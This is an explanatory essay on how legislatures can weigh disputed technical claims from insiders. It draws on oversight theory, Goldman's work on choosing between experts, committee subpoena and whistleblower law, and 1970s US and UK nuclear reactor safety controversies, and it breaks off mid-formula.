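# Can legislatures evaluate technical insider claims about frontier AI risk?

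## What a legislature must judge, and the means it has

A technical insider is a current or former employee, contractor or official who knows a technology from working on it. Insiders sometimes tell a legislature, such as the US Congress or the UK Parliament, that the technology is dangerous or that an employer has misdescribed it. Engineers and officials have done this with nuclear reactors, weapons, surveillance programmes and airliners. More recently, researchers have done it with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. An insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower, though the legal definition varies by statute.

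Legislators face much the same difficulty whatever the machine. The insider and the employer both know more than the members do, and the employer replies that the insider is wrong, or is right about a detail that doesn't matter. The members could not have produced the claim themselves, and few could follow the calculation behind it. They still have to decide whether to hold a hearing, demand documents or change the law, and leaving the law alone usually favours the employer.

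Oversight is a legislature's examination of what the executive or a regulated industry does. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz divided it into "police patrols", in which Congress looks for problems itself, and "fire alarms", in which it relies on outsiders to report them. The Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, still uses the division in its *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). A disclosure by an insider is a fire alarm. On this model, the advantage of alarms is that Congress can start from existing expert analysis. This becomes a problem when a technical claim is disputed, because that analysis usually belongs to the insider or the employer.

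### Three kinds of claim

In a hypothetical case, an engineer resigns from a company that makes the grips that clamp cable-car cabins to a moving cable, and goes to a legislative committee.

The engineer says that the company's laboratory tested twelve grips on an iced cable in March and two slipped, but that the company's report to the safety regulator listed ten tests and no slips. This is a claim of fact, meaning a statement that something happened or is done in a certain way, which records or witnesses can confirm. The committee can check it without understanding friction, but it needs the laboratory log, the report as the regulator received it, and a conversation with the technician who ran the rig.

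The engineer adds that the grip is unsafe in icy weather. That is a technical judgement, a statement of what known facts mean for safety or performance, on which experts may differ. The company might concede both slips but answer that the laboratory put far more ice on the cable than would form on any mountain, and that a second brake catches a slipping cabin anyway. More paperwork won't settle this. Engineers who work for neither side would need the full data, and preferably some grips. They would repeat the test under conditions both sides had accepted beforehand, and identify which assumption explains any remaining disagreement.

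The engineer also makes a forecast, giving a one in five chance that a cabin will fall at a certain resort within ten years. A forecast is a statement about what will or may happen, often with a probability that no record can yet confirm. Ten years without a fall would do little to test this one, since the engineer gave that outcome four chances in five. But the committee can still examine the number. It works out at about 2.2 per cent a year, which an analyst can compare with the accident history of similar lifts. If forty resorts use the same grip, each with the same independent risk, the forecast implies nearly one fall a year among them, and only about a 7 per cent chance of three years with none. A few years of records can therefore discredit a forecast about a large fleet. For a single installation, or an event with no precedent, the committee has little to go on except the reasoning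 behind the number and the forecaster's earlier record.

Insiders seldom separate these three kinds of claim. "They hid the failures, the grip is unsafe and somebody is going to die" contains all three. A committee that proves the company hid the failed tests may also come to believe the forecast of a death, although the laboratory log contains nothing about its probability. The company can exploit the same confusion by ridiculing the forecast and never responding to the evidence in the log.

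Kenneth Lowande sorts the conclusions of oversight reports along similar lines, into findings about past events, evaluations of those events, predictions and recommendations. The Congressional Research Service recommends his scheme to committee staff. Recommendations differ from the other three. Whether to ban the grip depends on what risk people should have to bear, and an engineer has no more authority on that question than an elected member.

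### Choosing between rival experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly. Alvin Goldman thought this too bleak. His paper *Experts* (2001) considers a novice who must choose between two experts who contradict each other, and who cannot become an expert first. The novice has five possible sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, their track records, and agreement from other experts. All five are harder to use when nearly everyone who understands the technology works for the firms that sell it.

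Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess. But the novice can watch two experts debate, and if one rebuts every point while the other rebuts none, that is some evidence that the first knows the subject better. Goldman warns against reading too much into speed and smoothness, which a witness can acquire through coaching without knowing any more. A large firm can pay for that coaching. The insider may have had to leave the documents behind, and will then look weaker in argument than a chief engineer who can quote from them.

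Counting heads is the natural next step, and here Goldman has a small proof. Suppose engineer X vouches for the grip. What this is worth depends on a ratio: the probability that X would vouch for a safe grip, divided by the probability that X would vouch for an unsafe one. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 4, and the novice should multiply the odds that the grip is safe by four. Now engineer Y agrees. The multiplier for Y is

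P(Y agrees | X vouches, grip safe) ÷ P(Y agrees | X vouches, grip unsafe).

If Y ran separate tests and is as reliable as X, the ratio for Y's agreement is also 4, and the two multiply to 16. If Y agrees with X nine times in ten whether the grip is safe or not, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing, and neither would agreement from a hundred more like Y. Y doesn't have to be completely independent of X, though. Y's agreement is still some evidence if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong, for instance because Y looked for flaws in X's reasoning.

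Engineers at one firm share test data, software and managers, so forty signatures on a letter may be worth little more than one. The same applies to insiders, since ten former colleagues who all learned of the slips from one memo are a single source. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but he argues that the proof that opinions without independence add nothing depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the principle is not true in general. Either way, a committee does better to ask how each expert arrived at a view than to count the experts who hold it.

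Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the certifier vouches that someone has mastered the methods and beliefs the certifier thinks fundamental. If the advanced work happens inside a few firms, the best credential is a senior job at one of them. The insider and the company's witness both have that credential, so it doesn't help a legislature choose between them. It also makes an outside academic look underqualified, even though the academic may be the only one of the three with nothing at stake.

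Goldman's discussion of interests cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug company sponsors. That gap could arise without anyone lying. Interests are among the easier things for a layperson to find out, but Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because it leaves no unbiased group for comparison. A firm's engineers have salaries and perhaps shares that depend on the product, and the person who resigned may have a grievance or a lawsuit. Goldman adds that research communities can exaggerate their evidence to outsiders to improve their funding, which could apply to people who study a danger as well as to people who sell the product. Because people on different sides can all have interests, knowing those interests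 helps a legislature more in deciding which statements need a second source than in deciding who is right.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. In 2000, only an astronomer could assess the claim that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check it. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right shows their expertise even to people who have none. Disasters are rare, so neither the worried engineer nor the confident manager will have much of a record of predicting them, but both will have a record on smaller matters, such as how earlier tests would turn out or how fast a part would wear. Those predictions are in the firm's files, and a juror, as Goldman points out, has no opportunity to collect them.

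The more recent *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman and doubts that laypeople can reliably reach a better justified judgement in such disputes. It may be right about a novice who only listens, but a committee can also send for the files.

### What a committee can compel

A US congressional committee gets most of its information by asking for it. Its staff phone people, request documents and hold interviews, and the Congressional Research Service regards this informal work as the larger, though unseen, part of congressional investigations. Individual members can also make enquiries, but only committees can hold official hearings or compel anyone to cooperate.

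At a hearing, witnesses usually read a statement and members then question them, often in alternating turns of fixed length. Witnesses have no right to cross-examine one another or to present their own evidence. The insider and the company's engineer therefore have the debate that Goldman's novice learns from only if a member puts one side's points to the other. Testimony is often under oath, and a wilful lie under oath about something material is perjury. Even without an oath, a knowingly false statement to a committee investigation can bring up to five years in prison. These penalties give some weight to claims of fact but much less to the other kinds of claim, because it is very hard to prove that an engineer who called a grip safe, or put the odds at one in five, didn't believe it.

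Staff interviews suit technical detail better. The formal version is the deposition, an interview under oath with a transcript, which committee lawyers can conduct with no member present. Depositions are private, so witnesses may be franker, and staff can check an accusation before anyone repeats it in public. In the 119th Congress, which began in 2025, the House gave deposition power to every standing committee except Rules. Only some Senate committees have it.

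Congressional committees can back their requests with a subpoena, a legally enforceable order to testify or hand over documents. Most House committee chairs can issue one alone. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair act without the consent of the senior minority member. The inquiry must serve a legislative purpose, but courts interpret this requirement broadly.

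A recipient who refuses risks contempt, which has three forms:

- Under a statute of 1857 the House or Senate can refer the refusal for prosecution, with up to a year in prison on conviction. The Justice Department claims the last word on whether to prosecute, and a conviction doesn't necessarily produce the documents.
- The chamber can sue, and a court can then order the recipient to comply.
- The chamber can arrest and detain the person itself, though neither chamber appears to have done so since the 1930s.

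Congress has seldom gone to prosecutors or the courts to get information, Garvey (2021) told a House subcommittee; in most dealings with the executive branch, a request or an unenforced subpoena is enough. Private companies have sometimes refused to comply. Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, would not give a House subcommittee the unused footage from the documentary *The Selling of the Pentagon*. The full committee voted 25 to 13 for contempt, but some members feared for press freedom, and the House sent the matter back to the committee.

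Committees can also take evidence in private. A House committee must hear testimony in closed session if a majority decides that the testimony may "defame, degrade, or incriminate" someone, and releasing it normally takes another majority vote. In a classified briefing, cleared members or staff receive secret information that they are not allowed to repeat. Closed sessions and classified briefings can bring out things that no witness would say in public, but they exclude most of the outside experts who could have spotted a mistake.

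In the UK Parliament, select committees do the equivalent work. The House of Commons delegates to them a power to send for "persons, papers and records" that is, on paper, much like the American one. The Constitution Society's *Select Committees and Coercive Powers* says they obtain much of their information by consent, and recalls the confusion in 2011 when Rupert and James Murdoch at first refused to attend an inquiry into phone hacking. The same inquiry accused three witnesses of misleading it. According to the Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them?*, the Commons referred the accusation to its privileges committee in 2012, and that committee found that two of the three had deliberately misled the inquiry. Their only punishment was an admonishment by the House in October 2016. The Hansard Society also reports that Dominic Cummings, a former director of the campaign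 to leave the European Union, later declined an invitation to give evidence on "fake news" and then refused the committee's formal order.

In May 2021 the privileges committee published a draft bill to make ignoring a select committee's summons a crime punishable by a fine or imprisonment, according to Wired-Gov's summary. The constitutional obstacle is Article 9 of the Bill of Rights, which keeps courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. As The Critic explained, the committee conceded that even its preferred option would encroach on that protection. The committee recommended legislation again in June 2022, and the government replied in October. The UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts* lists the inquiry as ending in May 2024. A British committee that wants the cable-car company's test log therefore depends far more on the company's fear of looking bad.

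### How insiders may lawfully reach Congress

US federal employees have had a statutory right to give Congress information since 1912. The current U.S. Code provision, *Employees' right to petition Congress* (2023), forbids interfering with or denying that right. But the executive branch has long maintained that agencies may control what their staff tell Congress directly.

Protection from punishment came later, chiefly through the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), the Act bars managers from retaliating against employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", among other things. Employees needn't prove the charge, and a bad motive doesn't forfeit protection, but the Act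 doesn't protect mere disagreement over policy. The board that hears these cases decides whether a danger is substantial and specific by considering how likely the harm is, when it might come and how bad it would be. An engineer with a test log should meet this standard easily, but someone who warns of a grave harm that is distant and undated has a weaker case, because a danger's specificity depends on its likelihood and timing.

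The Act excludes the intelligence agencies. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) describes the separate route that a 1998 law gives their employees and contractors. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a false statement to Congress. A difference of opinion about policy does not qualify. The complaint goes first to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. An employee whose complaint the inspector general rejects or misreports may approach those committees directly, but only after notifying the agency head and following the head's security instructions. The law originally had no protection against reprisal. A presidential directive added some protection in 2012, and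 Congress later put it into statute.

No single law protects private employees who blow the whistle. A statute for employees of federal contractors covers disclosures to members of Congress and committee representatives, while other private employees depend on whatever Congress has enacted for their industry. These laws are so scattered that the Congressional Research Service assembled its *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* by searching the statute books for words like "discharge", "demote" and "retaliate" near the word "employee". Two engineers with the same evidence can therefore face quite different risks in talking to the same committee. Congressional offices are also under no obligation to work with whistleblowers, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress*. The Ombuds advises the House on how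 to handle whistleblowers but cannot accept disclosures itself.

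## Reactor engineers and the reactor risk study before Congress, 1976 to 1979

At the start of February 1976, three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear energy division in San Jose, California, and called reporters. Gregory Minor had been responsible for the design of safety and control systems, Richard Hubbard had designed control rooms, and Dale Bridenbaugh had led an industry group that reviewed the devices for containing radiation. All three said they would work full time for a measure on California's June ballot that would curb reactor construction.

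A few weeks earlier, Robert Pollard had resigned from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. He had been coordinating the licensing review of Indian Point 3, a reactor on the Hudson River north of New York City. In the NRC press release *NRC Investigates Employee's Allegations* (1976), its chairman, William Anders, admitted that he had learned of the resignation from Mike Wallace of CBS during a filmed interview. Pollard had handed it to a supervisor a few minutes before.

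The engineers' motives drew attention at once. According to TIME's *The San Jose Three*, the General Electric men all belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group that taught reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh conceded that its classes might have "sensitized" them to nuclear hazards. They also objected to American plans to sell reactors abroad and to India's test of an atomic bomb, which have no bearing on whether a cooling system works. A company spokesman insisted that they had never raised "any broad concern" with management, but the engineers said they had told their superiors of their doubts. A few memos could have settled that dispute, but they would not have helped anyone evaluate the reactors.

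From 18 February to 4 March, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members came from both the House and the Senate, held hearings on the charges made by all four. Its transcript, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), fills 1,797 pages in two volumes.

### How the committee tested the charges

Some of the alleged defects were specific. The concrete pedestal under a reactor might not withstand a violent jolt or a sudden change of temperature. Fresh fuel in storage might start a chain reaction while crews fought a nearby fire. Training simulators were out of date, and control rooms differed from plant to plant. The core spray, which showers water on the fuel if a reactor loses its coolant, might not spread the water properly.

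The NRC was the first to respond, saying in January that its technical staff had already examined and resolved every issue Pollard had raised so far. It nevertheless ordered two inquiries, and gave the technical one to the director of the office where Pollard had worked. A special task group then went through Pollard's list, and senior managers reviewed its work. At the end of March the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1976) told Representative Benjamin Gilman that the task group had found "adequate consideration" of every subject on the list, and that the concerns of the three General Electric engineers were getting the same. But staff can consider a defect at length and still be wrong to accept it, which is what Pollard said had happened.

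The Joint Committee could also consult the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of specialists, separate from the NRC's staff, who by law reviewed each application to build or run a power reactor. On 17 February, Anders asked the Advisory Committee to examine the four engineers' statements, and one of its working groups did so in public. Its members testified to the Joint Committee on 24 February that the issues were "for the most part" not new to them. On 15 March, the Joint Committee sent them ten written questions, including one about why they had qualified that statement and which issues were new.

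The advisory committee's chairman, Moeller (1976), answered in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony* that six issues were new to the committee. The NRC's staff had looked at four of them, decided they were not a problem, and so never mentioned them to the advisers. On the fifth, the advisers had discussed the layout of control rooms, but never complete standardisation as a way to reduce human error. On the sixth, the core spray, they had not known of a European test or of recent tests by General Electric. They searched their files and found that they had never received the minutes of a September 1974 meeting between the company and the NRC's predecessor.

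This was a good question for a legislature because it required no engineering knowledge. Asking about four hedging words in the testimony revealed that a document was missing and that the staff decided which problems their independent reviewers heard about. The Joint Committee also asked whether the staff ever toned down safety issues. Moeller recalled only a few matters that the staff could have identified more clearly or sooner. But he acknowledged that some staff members liked to have a solution nearly ready before they reported a problem, and that this might affect when they reported it.

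On substance, the advisers largely sided with the NRC. They thought the public could have confidence in the quality of the staff's reviews. Asked how many unresolved safety issues a plant could have before it should shut down, they sorted the issues into five grades of seriousness and said a plant could safely have many in the lowest three. They would tolerate only a few at a time in the fourth grade, which covered unlikely accidents with serious consequences. They couldn't give a number, and said the decision rested mainly on engineering judgement.

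### What became of the allegations

The NRC's staff concluded that the new core spray test results raised no significant safety concern, although General Electric was still studying the oldest reactors when Moeller wrote. The engineers had been right that the tests existed and were worth examining.

Bridenbaugh had worked on the Mark I, an early General Electric containment that carries steam from a burst pipe into a ring-shaped pool of water, where it condenses. The designers had not allowed for the full force of the steam on the pool and its supports, and the NRC later made owners strengthen both. Three reactors with Mark I containments melted down at Fukushima in 2011 after a tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling, a different failure from the one that had worried Bridenbaugh.

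Pollard's allegations are easier to follow, because they refer to particular valves and cables. Each pipe that runs through a reactor's containment wall needs valves to seal it after an accident. The NRC's design criteria allowed four arrangements, using valves that were locked shut or closed automatically, unless another arrangement was shown to be acceptable. Pollard (1976), in *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process*, wrote that many pipes at Indian Point 3 had none of the four, and that the owner proposed to have an operator close some valves by hand. The staff of the NRC's predecessor had concluded in 1973 that the design met the "intent" of the criteria. By Pollard's account, the NRC's containment specialists, when asked why, replied that they knew the design didn't comply, that other licensed plants were no different, and that it was too late to change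 it.

Anyone with the drawings and the criteria could have checked the first part, and the specialists could have confirmed or denied the conversation under oath. Whether it is safe to rely on an operator, however, is a technical judgement. The word "intent" let the staff answer a factual claim with a judgement.

Pollard also objected to the wiring at Indian Point 2, which was already running. Safety systems come in duplicate or triplicate, which protects a plant only if one accident can't disable all the copies. At Indian Point 2, the cables shared a single tunnel, and the emergency diesel generators stood together in a sheet-metal building. According to a document Pollard quoted from the NRC's files, a subcommittee of the advisory committee "was 'appalled'" when it heard about this at a 1970 meeting.

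The Joint Committee asked the advisers about that word too. Moeller reported that it did not appear in their minutes, but that the minutes did show that neither the subcommittee nor the full committee had been happy with the electrical design, and that the owner had then made several changes. Pollard's quotation reads like the staff's own account of the meeting, so both men may have been right. The important disagreement was about the changes. The owner had built a concrete wall to protect the generators' shared control panel from an exploding diesel, but had not built one between the diesels.

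Pollard also made a forecast to the press, calling the plants "an accident waiting to happen". TIME's *Weighing the Evidence* reported that Charles Luce, chairman of the owner, Consolidated Edison, replied that the plant had run for twelve years without harming the public. Indian Point 2 and 3 ran until 2020 and 2021 without the accident Pollard predicted. But neither record proves much about the plants' safety. A reactor with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, a risk no regulator would accept, would still have an 89 per cent chance of running for twelve years without one. Two such reactors would have about a 40 per cent chance of both running for 45 years without a disaster.

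### A committee that promoted what it oversaw

The committee members who heard this testimony answered to Congress for both the growth of the nuclear industry and the restraints on it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974), a memo to President Ford, describes a bill that required them to report every year to both Houses on the "development, use, and control of nuclear energy". In *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called the committee's chairman, John Pastore, the Senate's "leading booster of atomic power", but also noted that Pastore had invited the four engineers to testify.

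It is hard to say how much this affected the inquiry. The written questions were pointed, and a committee that wanted only to protect the industry would hardly have asked whether the staff toned down bad news. But two bodies that had already approved the plants did most of the checking.

Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission for much the same reason. The agency had both promoted and regulated nuclear power until January 1975, when the NRC took over regulation. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee and divided its work among other committees. When the NRC had bad news about reactor risk in January 1979, its chairman sent the same letter to the heads of three subcommittees, two in the House and one in the Senate. One was Morris Udall of Arizona, whose earlier letters had prompted the controversy.

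### The study that put a number on the risk

The Joint Committee had known about the study since August 1972, when the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told the committee's chairman that the agency would study reactor accidents. The results were to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what companies must pay after a nuclear accident. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, which involved some sixty scientists and cost three million dollars. The commission had its own regulatory staff comment on a 1974 draft (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). The NRC published the final Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, in October 1975.

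According to an NRC statement by Hendrie (1979), the press release put the yearly chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion. It also said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

No commercial reactor had yet suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, so Rasmussen's team could not get such figures by counting accidents. They calculated the probability from the failure rates of parts, using two kinds of diagram. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) describes these as the same logic run in opposite directions. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from a failure, such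 as "no cooling water", and traces backward through its possible causes. Its branches join at "and" gates, where all the causes must occur together, and "or" gates, where any one is enough.

Take an imaginary reactor in which a pipe breaks once in a hundred years. Two pumps stand ready, and either can supply enough water alone. The event tree has a pipe break, then a branch for pump A and a branch for pump B, and the core melts only on the path where both pumps fail. A fault tree for pump A might show that its motor fails to start six times in a thousand and its valve sticks four times in a thousand. An "or" gate joins these, so the pump fails about ten times in a thousand, or once in a hundred. Pump B is identical. The chance of a melt in any year is then

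0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

This approach is appealing because engineers can test a pump hundreds of times to learn how often it fails, but they can't wait a million years to observe a rare accident.

But multiplying the two pumps' failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent. The general rule is

P(A fails and B fails) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

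Suppose the cables of both pumps run through one tray, and that once in a thousand times when the pumps are needed, a fire or a bad batch of parts has disabled both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance of losing both pumps is now about 0.001 + 0.0001, or 0.0011, where it used to be 0.0001. The chance of a melt rises from one in a million to eleven in a million, although the shared failure is ten times rarer than the breakdown of a single pump. Once A has failed, B fails about one time in ten. Adding a third pump wired through the same tray barely helps, as it removes only the small part of the risk that came from independent breakdowns. (Goldman's point about experts who merely repeat one another has the same arithmetic behind it.)

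### How Udall got a review

Udall, who chaired the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, held hearings on WASH-1400 in June 1976. The staff of the committee's energy subcommittee published a critical report in January 1977. The executive summary bothered Udall most because it was the part that the public and politicians read. He later said on *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television programme, that people had used the study to help pass the Price-Anderson Act and to tell the public to relax.

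On 14 March 1977 Udall asked the NRC to have a group, including outside critics, write a new summary. The NRC refused, saying the old one would still represent its authors' views, but it offered an independent review of other scientists' comments on the study and of the state of the method. In June Udall replied that he disagreed about the summary, but he did not press the point. He insisted instead that the review concentrate on what the study "does and does not tell us about reactor safety". This request was better than his first because Udall, who could not check a fault tree himself, specified the question for people who could.

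Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the seven-member group that the NRC assembled. Its members included Frank von Hippel of Princeton, who had published widely read criticism of the study; Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body; and Herbert Kouts, who had run reactor safety research for the government. The others were Robert Budnitz of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, William Rowe of the Environmental Protection Agency and Fredrik Zachariasen of the California Institute of Technology.

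One could object to how the group's members were chosen. Saul Levine, the NRC's research director, had played a central part in preparing WASH-1400, and he approached Lewis and drew up the charter and the list of members with him. In 1978, before the group had finished, Budnitz accepted a job as Levine's deputy. Lewis kept him on and told the NRC's chairman that there was "no end to such things", since Kouts had worked for the old commission and von Hippel had criticised the study in public. He rejected the idea that only people with no experience of a subject were credible. With so few experts to choose from, a balance of known biases was probably the best anyone could do, and it gave the group's unanimous criticisms more weight than they would have had from von Hippel alone.

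### What the group found

Lewis and colleagues reported in September 1978, after twelve meetings. They thought that event trees and fault trees were sound methods and wanted the NRC to use them more. They praised the study as an honest, pioneering effort. But they could not say whether its estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, and they were certain that its error bounds were greatly understated.

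These two conclusions are compatible. Rasmussen's team had omitted or understated some dangers, which would make the true risk higher than its estimate. It had also underestimated operators' ability to improvise in an emergency and had often chosen cautious values for uncertain quantities, which would make the true risk lower. Lewis's group had no way to determine the net effect. Rasmussen's team claimed that its results were accurate to within a factor of five either way. Lewis's group was sure that this range was too narrow, but declined to offer its own.

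Their most damaging example was a common-cause calculation. A boiling water reactor stops its chain reaction by driving control rods into the core, and Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in a trillion attempts, or 10⁻¹². If one failure in every hundred takes the other rods with it, all three fail once in a million, or 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product:

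√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

An ordinary average of the same two figures is about one in two million, 500 times as high, and the team had no good reason to prefer one kind of average to the other. The lower bound was also absurd, since it assumed away the problem the team was trying to measure. The group wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind" and that the NRC's staff should have given up defending the calculation long ago.

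Actual experience suggested otherwise. At the Kahl reactor in Germany, all the new relays in the emergency shutdown circuit had turned out to have the same defect, because their plastic coating hadn't cured properly. From that single failure in 659 reactor-years, the NRC's staff had since estimated that a shutdown system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the rate in WASH-1400. One failure is limited evidence for an estimate, but inspectors had found a similar fault in an American plant before it started up.

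A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had also shown that a common cause could disable several supposedly independent safety systems. Workers started the fire on 22 March 1975, and it disabled the systems by spreading through the cables. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and the only water still reaching the reactor came from a small pump meant for another purpose, but they repaired the valves in time. This was the accident that shook Minor, who told reporters that he had thought the designers "had built in overkill".

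Rasmussen's team had analysed this fire too. The last four valves failed at five and a half hours because the shared tank that supplied their compressed air had run out. The team treated the failure as a random breakdown and calculated a 63 per cent chance that the valves could have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have roughly a one in seven chance of going 500 on the next.

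The owner of Browns Ferry had broken the NRC's rules on keeping cables apart, the kind of hazard Pollard had alleged at Indian Point, where he thought only "sheer good luck" was preventing a common failure. The group did not examine Pollard's charges, but its findings supported the general worry behind them. It was unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk, and it listed cable separation among the problems that fault trees could miss.

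It was less critical of the study's use of expert opinion where data ran out. People with long experience can estimate quite well, as racecourse odds show. The exception was events nobody had experienced, such as the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, then the subject of a separate dispute in Britain.

Von Hippel went further than the rest of the group. In a footnote, he doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show, with high confidence, that a core melt was much less likely than the accident-free record implied. The group acknowledged that none of its members was an expert on human error, so they relied on outside advice about it. As non-biologists, they also could not choose between two models of radiation and cancer. If the alternative model held for all cancers over a lifetime, the study's estimate of cancers would have to rise fourfold.

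The group agreed with Udall about the executive summary, which was written for the public in what the group called a "generally soothing tone". The summary compared the early deaths from a reactor accident with deaths from drowning or air travel, which left out the cancers that would appear years later. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was critical of the industry, accused the study team of dishonesty for leaving out material on quality control, but the group rejected that charge.

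### The NRC withdraws its endorsement

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. Hendrie, its chairman, sent Congress a statement that withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. The NRC also no longer considered reliable the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident. Staff could send out copies of WASH-1400 only with the review and the statement attached. They could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision, and they had to identify past decisions that had relied on those probabilities. They could still use the study's method to compare designs and to rank accidents by importance.

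A few days later, several of the people involved disagreed on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report about what had happened. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the industry's claim to have proved reactors safe had been "demolished". John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built reactors, said the NRC hadn't really withdrawn its endorsement, because it meant to use the techniques more. Lewis said reactors were no less safe than before, but people were less clear about how safe they were.

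Lewis's reading fits the report best. Even Udall, who was delighted with the outcome, slightly misstated it when he said that Rasmussen had tried to "quantify things that aren't quantifiable", because the group had recommended more of this kind of analysis, with honest error bounds. Udall's oversight still succeeded. He rightly suspected that people were relying on the study too heavily, and he didn't have to know whether reactors were safe to see that.

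Lewis had also written to Udall in November 1977 to suggest that reactors have an independent board to investigate accidents, as aviation did, so that the regulator didn't have to judge its own performance. Serious accidents usually follow smaller ones of the same kind, and a board could learn from those. In 1978 Udall, of the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, forwarded the letter to the NRC and asked what legislation the board would require.

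On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, letting coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had listed small losses of coolant and human error among the important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect that finding.

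## A chief scientist's doubts about reactor vessels before the UK Parliament, 1974 to 1982

The reactor that melted at Three Mile Island was a pressurised water reactor (PWR), in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. Just over five years earlier, Britain's largest electricity producer, the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), had asked for more than thirty PWRs. The CEGB ran the power stations of England and Wales. Its nuclear stations used British-designed gas-cooled reactors, and the newest were years late.

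In December 1973, Arthur Hawkins, the CEGB's chairman, told the House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology that he wanted 18 new stations by 1983, nearly all with two reactors each. He preferred an American design from Westinghouse because it was proven. Sixteen months earlier, he had told the same committee that he might need only one nuclear station before the 1980s.

Airey Neave, a Conservative member who had worked on the Nuremberg prosecutions, asked Hawkins whether any PWR of the proposed size, 1,300 megawatts, was running. Hawkins named one at Zion, Illinois, then conceded it produced just under 1,100 and said he didn't mind whether the figure was 1,200 or 1,300. Neave could win this exchange without knowing any physics, because "proven" was a factual claim that could be checked against a list of the world's power stations.

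The existing reactors had not been running for long either. In the Commons debate of 2 May 1974, the energy secretary, Eric Varley, put American experience at about 10 reactor-years for large PWRs and 40 for smaller ones (Hansard, 1974). No vessel had burst in that time, but the record, like the twelve safe years at Indian Point, was too short to show that the risk was tiny. Anyone making that case had to argue from how steel behaves.

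### How a crack in thick steel becomes a burst

Sir Alan Cottrell, the government's chief scientific adviser, was a metallurgist of international standing. Unlike the American engineers, he had not resigned, and he had not taken a complaint to Parliament. Arthur Palmer, the inquiry's Labour chairman, told the Commons that some of the committee had heard "only by chance" that Cottrell had written an interesting paper. They asked for it, and his memorandum reached them on 22 January 1974.

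The chief scientist's doubts concerned the steel vessel that holds the fuel in a pressurised water reactor. The vessel is about 15 feet wide and 45 feet high, and the water inside is at about a ton per square inch, or 150 times atmospheric pressure. The emergency cooling pumps are meant to refill the vessel if a pipe breaks, but they would be of little use if the vessel itself split open.

Large welded structures contain small cracks. When a crack in stressed steel grows, the steel on either side relaxes and releases stored energy, while tearing the steel at the tip uses energy. In the simplest case, the energy released rises with the square of the crack's length, while the energy used rises in proportion to the length. A short crack therefore doesn't grow, because growing would use more energy than it released. Beyond a critical length, growth releases more energy than it uses, and the crack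 can run through the steel in a fraction of a second with no increase in pressure.

For a crack that starts at the surface, the critical depth is roughly

a = (1/π) × (K/σ)²

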